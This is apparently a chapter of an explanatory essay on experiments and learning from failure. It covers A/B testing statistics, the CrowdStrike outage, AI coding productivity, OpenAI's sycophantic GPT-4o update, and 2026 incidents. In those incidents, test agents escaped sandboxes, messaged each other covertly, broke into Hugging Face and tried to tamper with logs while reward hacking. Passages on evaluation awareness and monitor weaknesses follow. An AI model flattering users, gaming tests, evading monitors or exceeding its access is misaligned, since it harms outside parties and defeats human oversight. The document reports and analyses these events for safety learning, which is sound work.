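where σ² is the variance of the measure, a statistic for how much it varies from one visitor to another, and Δ is the smallest difference that the designers want to detect. Each visitor counts as 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The difference is 0.0025. The shop therefore needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025², or about 122,000 visitors in each group.

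The 16 comes from two conventions. Analysts usually accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large in either direction less than 5 per cent of the time, so it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which requires another 0.84. The true difference must then be 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2σ²/n). Setting Δ equal to 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives 15.7 × σ² / Δ², and analysts round the 15.7 up to 16.

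Because the formula divides by the square of Δ, detecting half the difference takes four times as many visitors. A site with a million visitors a day could gather the 243,000 people for this test in about six hours, though it should still run the test for the full week. A shop with 5,000 visitors a day would need seven weeks, so a trial that costs almost nothing to set up can still have a long feedback delay.

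Comparing this week with last week, without random assignment, can give a misleading result. Kohavi and colleagues give an example from a Microsoft property site. In a proper experiment, a new design raised the click rate by about 2 per cent. Comparing the new design in the second week with the old one in the first would have given an improvement of more than 11 per cent, most of it due to other differences between the weeks.

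Without an experiment, a severe mistake can go uncorrected for months. When Microsoft's Office Online site replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars, responses fell by more than 80 per cent, and the team took eight months to notice, analyse and replace the new version. Kohavi and colleagues think a drop of 3 per cent would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

### How often the experts were right

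Every idea in Microsoft's experiments had seemed worth building to somebody, but Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse. A team that releases ten such ideas untested may gain very little overall, because the bad ones roughly cancel out the good ones. It gains much more if it tests them and keeps only the three or four that work. The team at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported in 2013 that its success rate was below a third, since engineers had already made most of the easy improvements.

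O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, lists even higher failure rates at other companies, with 90 per cent at the travel site Booking.com and as much as 96.1 per cent at Google. It also warns that such figures probably come from a narrow class of ideas that are easy to test, such as changes to a page's design. Selection may affect Microsoft's figure too, because teams tend to test the ideas they are unsure about. Kohavi and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since at Amazon, where it was common to test every new feature, fewer than half succeeded.

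The researchers also ran a quiz in which more than 200 people guessed the results of eight experiments. For each one, they chose whether one version did better, the other did better, or there was no significant difference. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, when random guessing would give 2.7. Nobody got six right, although random guessing would have produced about four such scores in 200. Because people did worse than chance, the questions were probably chosen for their surprising answers, which makes the quiz poor evidence about ordinary judgement. The record of one success in three is better evidence that experts overrate their ideas, but it doesn't show that their judgement is worthless, because nobody tested most of the ideas they had rejected.

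Some of those rejected ideas might have been valuable. Greg Linden, an engineer at Amazon, built a prototype that recommended products based on what was already in a customer's shopping basket. A senior vice-president opposed the idea, and Linden was told to stop. He ran an experiment anyway, and the feature proved highly profitable. If the trial had cost a million dollars, the vice-president's opinion would probably have prevailed.

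Even Kohavi and colleagues relied on some conventional wisdom. While urging companies to test their beliefs, they cite Boehm and call it well known that correcting an error in the requirements is 10 to 100 times cheaper than changing a finished product.

When good ideas are rare, many apparent successes are due to luck. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas work and the other 900 have no effect. Tests with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement will find about 80 of the good ideas. About 2.5 per cent of the useless ideas, or 22, will also look like improvements by chance. More than a fifth of the 102 apparent successes are then false. A team can identify most of the false ones by repeating the experiments that appeared to succeed, which it can afford if each trial is cheap.

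### What an experiment leaves out

An experiment large enough to detect a small rise in sales may be far too small to detect a rare harm. If none of the 122,000 people who saw the new page suffered a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 41,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a release to 100 million people would injure nearly 2,500.

Slow effects are also hard to measure. People may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, or dislike it until they get used to it. A measure can even move the wrong way at first. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that making a search engine worse increases the number of searches in the short term, because people have to try again to find an answer, but eventually they go elsewhere. Microsoft once tested whether people would return more often to its video site if advertisements came after the first video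 instead of before it. The team spent two weeks identifying a group of users and followed them for another six, which would still be too short to detect a harm that takes a year to develop. Returns rose by just over 2 per cent, too little to make up for losing more than half the advertisements shown.

An A/B test also assumes that what one person sees does not affect anybody in the other group. On a social network this is often false. If half the members get a tool for sending more messages, the other half receive more messages, and the difference between the groups understates the tool's effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same group. But people who don't use the service are in neither group, so the experiment doesn't measure harm to them.

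Companies try to catch side effects with guardrail metrics, measures that a change must not worsen, even if it achieves its main purpose. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of a paper on experiments at Microsoft, gives page load time as an example. A guardrail works only if somebody has thought of the harm and found a way to measure it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o chatbot model that users had seemed to like in an A/B test.

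### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors business computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe and block other programs. The sensor loads early when the computer starts, so that it is running before any malicious software. When an ordinary program tries to read memory it shouldn't, usually only that program crashes, but a similar fault in the kernel stops the whole machine.

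CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor went through long testing, including Microsoft's certification programme. Between versions, the company sent out small files that the existing sensor used to recognise new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these files as configuration data rather than code, but new data can make old code do something it has never done before.

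In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added detection of attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to communicate. The file that defined the new detection rules gave each rule 21 fields to check, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. This did no harm at first, because the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value.

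| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | All used a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | The test rule matched any value |
| First rules released to customers | They also had wildcards in the 21st field |
| Validation of the new rules in July | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

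On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, treated what it found as the address of some text, and crashed the computer when it tried to read from that address.

The earlier successes were weak evidence because every computer had run the same code with a wildcard in the same place. One test with a non-wildcard value there would have exposed the fault.

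CrowdStrike had also released the file to its customers without first trying it on a small group of them. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) reports that the outage affected more than 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

### When rollback fails

CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than 90 minutes, but this helped only computers that had not yet received it or could stay on long enough to download a replacement. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines stuck in reboot loops. Each time a computer restarted, it loaded the sensor, read the same file and crashed again. A technician often had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, the technician first had to find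 a recovery key. A company that runs a website can restore the old version on its own servers, but CrowdStrike's file was on its customers' computers and had disabled the machines that needed the correction.

The number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97 per cent of its level before the update by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The company counted all its Windows sensors, including those that had never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that technicians had repaired by each date was probably lower.

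The faulty code was easy to correct. CrowdStrike wrote a check on the number of fields the same day, and on 25 July it added another that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The mistake dated from February but took only days to fix in July, which is consistent with what Menzies and colleagues found about repairs. Nearly all the harm from the failure was to CrowdStrike's customers and to their passengers and patients.

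CrowdStrike sent out new rules quickly because a customer without them may be open to a new attack. This is a fair argument against waiting for weeks, but it does not justify skipping a short first stage. Windows computers use named pipes constantly, so the fault appeared almost at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in 1,000 of the machines that eventually crashed, about 8,500 would have failed, and the company could have stopped there. It now releases new rules in stages, pausing at each to collect data, and lets customers choose when to accept them. It also tests every field with something other than a wildcard.

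CrowdStrike had been cautious about new versions of the sensor but much less cautious about the files, although either could stop a computer. It should have matched its caution to how much harm each change could do.

### More code and less review

AI tools have since made code much quicker to write, but whether companies also learn faster depends on how well they check and use what the tools produce. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the shared program. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

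The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of this rise. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated that the tools increased output by a factor of 1.46. The exact size of the effect is in doubt, because developers had chosen when to start using the tools and two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The extra changes were apparently real work, since the typical pull request grew larger and more of them contained new features or corrections. The tools saved programmers' time, but monthly spending on one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

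Reviewers did not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 21 per cent of pull requests, down from about 39 per cent.

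He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. But this measure leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. CrowdStrike's mismatch would not have appeared in such figures for almost five months. Developers also made 2.6 times as many corrections as before, and the researchers could not tell how many of these repaired old faults rather than new ones from AI-written code.

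The thinner review may not be specific to AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. In a typical comparison, the share with a human review was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted the weight given to each contributor. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change. If they have less time for each line, they will review human-written code less carefully too.

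Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the effect on finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

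| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming in and the human work at the next stage. At this value, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. As an illustration, suppose output depends equally on the amount of code C and the amount of human effort H, both starting at 1. The standard formula with this elasticity is

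output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)⁻¹ᐟ³.

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and other programs. More new programs appeared overall, but their total use in the first three months did not rise in any marketplace. People may not have found the new programs yet, or the programs may not be much good, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The study also excludes most software that companies write for their own use. Its estimates depend on how developers were matched, because the tools were not assigned at random.

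A release that few people use provides little evidence, however cheap the code was. The shop in the earlier example needs about 122,000 visitors in each group whether a person or an AI tool wrote the new page. If the shop tests twice as many changes and gives each test separate visitors, each test gets half as many people, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect grows by about 41 per cent. Large sites can put the same visitors into several experiments at once, but must then check that the changes do not affect one another.

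## AI systems: a withdrawn update in 2025 and agent incidents in 2026

The AI models that write much of this new code also need testing, and the cost depends on the kind of experiment. Sending a model a prompt, which is a question or instruction, costs almost nothing, so a developer can try millions. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even the richest companies can afford few attempts.

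Releasing a model is also a trial. A company that runs the model on its own computers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can replace a bad version with the previous one. But once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them, and the company cannot get the copies back.

| Trial | Cost of the trial | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One test prompt | Almost nothing | Usually a bad answer that only the tester sees |
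| A test in which the model can run programs | Low for one attempt, high for thousands that run for days | Depends on what the model can reach |
| A frontier training run | Very high | Lost time and computing, and any harm the model does during training |
| Release of a hosted model | Low once the model exists | The company can withdraw the model but not undo the harm |
| Publication of weights | Low once the model exists | Nobody can recall the copies |

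### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it would "single-mindedly pursue human approval", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* put it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

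OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing the changes separately could not have revealed this. Combining them also made it hard to tell afterwards how much each had contributed, as it was when the Navy's engineers changed the J-4A's bearings and oil together.

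The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Results were generally good in offline tests, where the model answers prepared questions, but none of the offline tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who tested the model by talking to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

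The update had good test results, but a few experts felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then included those ratings in the results it measured. A model trained partly to win approval will probably win it, whether or not its answers are good for people. The experts' unease didn't depend on the ratings, so it deserved more weight than their small number suggested. This is easier to see in hindsight, though, and to judge the decision fairly, one would need to know how often the same experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

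OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the release had begun. The staged rollout gave little protection because it reached everybody in a day and the fault took two more days to notice.

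Nobody knows how many people acted on bad advice during those days. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a faulty update seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would harm 5,000 people. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate before release would require about 300,000 users with no serious harm among them, and somebody would have to recognise the harm when it happened. This is hard because a bad conversation leaves no crash report and may lead to a bad decision weeks later.

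OpenAI said it would now treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better measure but has a longer feedback delay. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the first account rather thin but compared the second to a good report on a software outage. OpenAI still expected to learn about some subtle faults only from real use, so its customers will continue to find some of them.

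### Agents outside the sandbox

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by running programs and using other tools. It can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that contains damage much as shielding does around an engine on a test stand.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with reduced safeguards to see what they were capable of. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around these controls, exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. The most serious intrusion was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data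 shared by developers, where the agents took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. No person had told them to do any of this. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and AI researchers have known about it for at least a decade. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An engine set to deliver more power than it can produce will fall short or break, but the agents kept trying other routes, some of which led to other companies' computers.

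Most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. Their written reasoning indicates that they expected the scoring program to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the rest of the attack could not have improved their scores.

Two outside groups also investigated: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping them under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two of its staff and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board. The agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could redact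 the report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

The number of agents matters because they were not independent. If 1,200 agents each have a small chance of finding a gap and work alone, one success compromises one sandbox, but once they share what they find, one success can help all of them. A test of a single agent would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk from the group, just as an engine's own shutdown rate is a poor guide to the risk from a maintenance mistake repeated on every engine.

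OpenAI writes that training "may have contributed" to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards for tasks they completed that way. A training run is a long series of trials that each cost little, and in this one the scoring reinforced some of the behaviour that later did damage.

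Experience with older models could also mislead engineers. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that kept trying to reach a goal over a long time. When earlier models met a barrier in the sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way round it. The earlier models had not tested the sandbox in this way, so its clean record with them was weak evidence that it would contain the new one.

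### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had evidence of the problem more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another became the first to reach the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity late that month. On 4 July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it went down. Staff blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had set up another board and regained access to the internet, and they attacked Hugging Face within days. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the agents to the intrusion the next day.

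The alarm that stopped the tests therefore came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. The trials produced evidence almost at once, but the people who could have acted on it either did not have it or did not see what it meant. In the early July repair, as in the changes to the Comet after the crash off Elba, engineers corrected the weaknesses they knew about and resumed before anyone understood the cause.

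A further warning is in dispute. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, a monitoring tool flagged a search for weaknesses on 27 June, but staff assumed the search was part of the test and let the programme continue. No court has ruled on this claim, but if it is true, the mistake is easy to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses. The staff needed to know whether the agents were attacking the target or the sandbox around it, and an alert that does not distinguish the two is hard to diagnose.

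Each of these events was a near miss like those NASA had with its booster seals. They caused little visible harm at first, so the work continued. OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot", although by then others had already been harmed.

### The August pause and the price of monitoring

OpenAI stopped the tests and held back the model most responsible for the attack. It also paused all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was also cautious because early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it was about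 to finish, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors that need little compute run all the time and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

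OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a good deal with the type of work. With a fixed amount of computing for such work, the company could run only 83 per cent as many trials as before (100/120). This reduction looks modest compared with 54 days of unnoticed failures.

The cost of monitoring looks less modest if a company counts only its own bills. Experts estimate that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If monitoring costs 20 per cent as much as inference, $15 million would pay to monitor $75 million worth of inference. If an incident cost OpenAI nothing else, monitoring would pay for itself only if it prevented at least one incident for every $75 million of inference.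 OpenAI also lost weeks of training and much of its engineers' time. One unnamed source told Reuters that about a quarter of its production engineers moved to security work in August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The $15 million also excludes the cost to other organisations, which is the largest omission.

### A second escape in September

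The new controls soon failed in a different place. An agent in a training run had to find a particular person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe enough, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's admission that its network controls had a gap.

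Reports differ on the date. NDTV gives 2 September, but IANS, which worked from OpenAI's own report, gives 20 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes OpenAI as saying that it restarted on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's date is probably missing a zero. The California complaint also gives the 20th but puts the pause at only five days, because OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. The 11 days apparently start when OpenAI stopped the affected run.

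The wider pause covered all training, testing and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. After July, an engineer might reasonably have hoped that better scoring would remove the problem, but in September the agent escaped despite correct scoring. One penalty in a long run may be too little to change what a model does, so the case doesn't show that better scoring is useless.

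During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, much as Rocketdyne had set off bombs in the F-1 instead of waiting for an accidental disturbance. After July, OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for tasks such as keeping logs and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service with such a connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other companies use, and its developers released a fix. OpenAI reported no route that agents could trivially exploit without the monitors detecting it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a later model may find routes that OpenAI's current agents missed.

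When OpenAI resumed on 1 October, it trained its frontier models with no internet access. This greatly reduces the harm a failure could do, but it also makes the trials less like real use, in which customers want agents to work on the live internet. Good behaviour during isolated training is weaker evidence of how a model will behave once connected, so some uncertainty that training could have resolved remains at release.

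OpenAI's assurances are hard for outsiders to check. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the company's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code and documents. They found several weaknesses, and agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported their findings in October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

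### More than 100 letters

OpenAI has also been searching its records for incidents it missed at the time. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by 26 September. The search covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and may take months. In some cases, models had used the internet in unintended ways, or OpenAI had, in hindsight, not restricted them properly. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident remained the worst OpenAI had found.

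These notices make OpenAI's earlier record harder to interpret. Until July an outside observer, and perhaps OpenAI's own management, would have thought that its tests had almost never harmed anybody. The rule of three is useful only if somebody would have noticed a failure, and here many failures had gone unnoticed or had not reached the people in charge. But the count may be rising only because OpenAI has begun to look for incidents, so the rise does not show that agents are escaping more often.

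The California complaint alleges at least 80 losses of control, 27 of which OpenAI had made public. It also alleges that about 700 agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team then spent two weeks on repairs. Bonta argues that users, other platforms and public bodies should not have to pay for containing such attacks. OpenAI chose how much to spend on the sandbox, but Hugging Face, which had no say, bore part of the loss. This is the same gap between private and total cost as in the first example of a test's value.

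OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It points to its investigation and its stronger monitoring, and argues that the suit singles it out for a risk that every large developer faces, according to Inc. Russia. Its second argument has some merit. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes. But a risk being common does not excuse a company that had signs of it in May. METR wants all developers to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

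OpenAI has since promised to give METR, Apollo Research and two other groups wider access, including access to unfinished models and training data. Apollo will be able to study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model receives a test as part of its input and may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests of physical parts may also be unrealistic, like the one on the Comet's overloaded cabin section, but an engine on a stand cannot detect a test and run differently because of it.

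In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that a task requires. They put models into more than 180 artificial situations designed to elicit such actions, grouped into 26 tests. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13 per cent of cases before training against this behaviour and in 0.4 per cent afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent.

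Some of the thirtyfold improvement may reflect better recognition of tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made covert actions rarer. The figures also come from situations built to provoke bad behaviour, so neither the 13 per cent nor the 0.4 per cent is an estimate of how often the models deceive ordinary users.

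If a model can recognise tests, a clean test record can understate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100 times when it takes a situation for real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. It will then misbehave in only one test in 1,000, and has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. After such a run, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.3 per cent, although the true rate in use is 1 per cent. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the fault.

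Researchers can make tests more realistic or examine records of real use. They can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. The most realistic test of an agent is also risky, because it gives the agent real tools and access to real systems that it could damage.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew about the test and reasoned at length about how to satisfy its scorer. The agent in September guessed which public benchmark its task came from and searched a copy of that benchmark's questions for the answer. In both cases the agent's attention to the test contributed to the bad behaviour, so a tester would have been wrong to assume that awareness always hides faults.

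### A trial that took a summer

Testers can ask a model most questions in seconds, but some of the most important ones are about what people can do with its help. One worry is that a model could guide an untrained person through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. Models do well on written biology questions, which are quick to ask, but written answers can't show whether a beginner could do the work by hand.

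In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models helped novices do laboratory work. It assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the help of AI models of the time or the internet alone. The results appeared in February 2026. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent).

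The models did not measurably help people finish the sequence, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. By the formula for A/B tests, a trial with about 76 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6 per cent can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. The models would have had to raise the success rate to nearly 18 per cent, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The result is fair evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

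The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Developers had released more capable ones before the results were published, and repeating the trial for each new model would take another laboratory, another group of novices and several more months. A developer can rerun a set of written questions overnight, so written tests are easier to keep current than the trial, though the trial is more informative. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but would probably take longer, so the model it tested would be even older by the time the results came out.

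An ethical trial could not test the danger directly either, because a participant who succeeded in making a weapon would have caused the harm that the trial was meant to prevent. Researchers can instead give novices harmless tasks that require similar skills, then estimate how much harder the real work would be.

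## Can AI developers learn from failure as aviation did?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks AI developers can learn from failure as aviation did. On 15 September 2026, at a business conference in San Francisco, he said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he named the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board as examples for AI companies to follow. He wanted the companies to learn from every accident, and to slow down if their safety work could not keep ahead of what their models could do.

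Altman had been talking about the attack on Hugging Face, so he seemed to be comparing it with an air crash. According to Financial Express, he later said he had not meant to equate the two and that a crash was "a much worse thing". He meant that an industry that learns quickly from small accidents may never have a large one.

Aviation offers some support for this more modest claim. The FAA used shutdowns of one engine to estimate the risk that a twin-engine airliner would lose both, without waiting for one to come down in the sea. But engineers already knew how the small failure was related to the large one. Altman's argument requires a similar relation between an agent that breaks into another company's computers and whatever a much more capable system might do.

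### What aviation could rely on

The harm from any one air accident is naturally limited. The worst, a collision between two airliners on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, but the rest of the aviation industry was still there to learn from it. The known AI accidents have been limited too, but it is much less clear what would limit a future one, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same faults.

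Investigators also need evidence. AI developers should have an advantage here, since they can record everything an agent does and run a saved copy of the model again in the same situation, which nobody can do with a wrecked Comet. But the records are enormous, and the agents in the July attack tried to tamper with logs. Logs also don't necessarily show why a model did something. The Farnborough engineers could point to a crack at the corner of a window, but the equivalent fault in a model may be spread over billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

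Aviation investigators don't need an airline's permission to start work. METR and Redwood Research were guests at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. Aviation's method does seem to work on AI when investigators have the power to use it, as they did after an earlier accident, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Because it happened on a road, transport investigators examined it and published detailed reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how the safety researcher Carl Macrae used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, some of them in the organisation rather than the software.

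Most AI accidents leave a much poorer record. Sean McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation's shared databases, so that developers could avoid one another's mistakes. By March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, almost all from the press. Journalists seldom have the technical details engineers need, so the editors began to look for official responses from the companies involved, and had labelled 163 reports as responses by the same month. Richards and colleagues found that only about five of these, or 3 per cent, met the database's own definition of a response. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began to post racist messages within a day of its release. Another concerned a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

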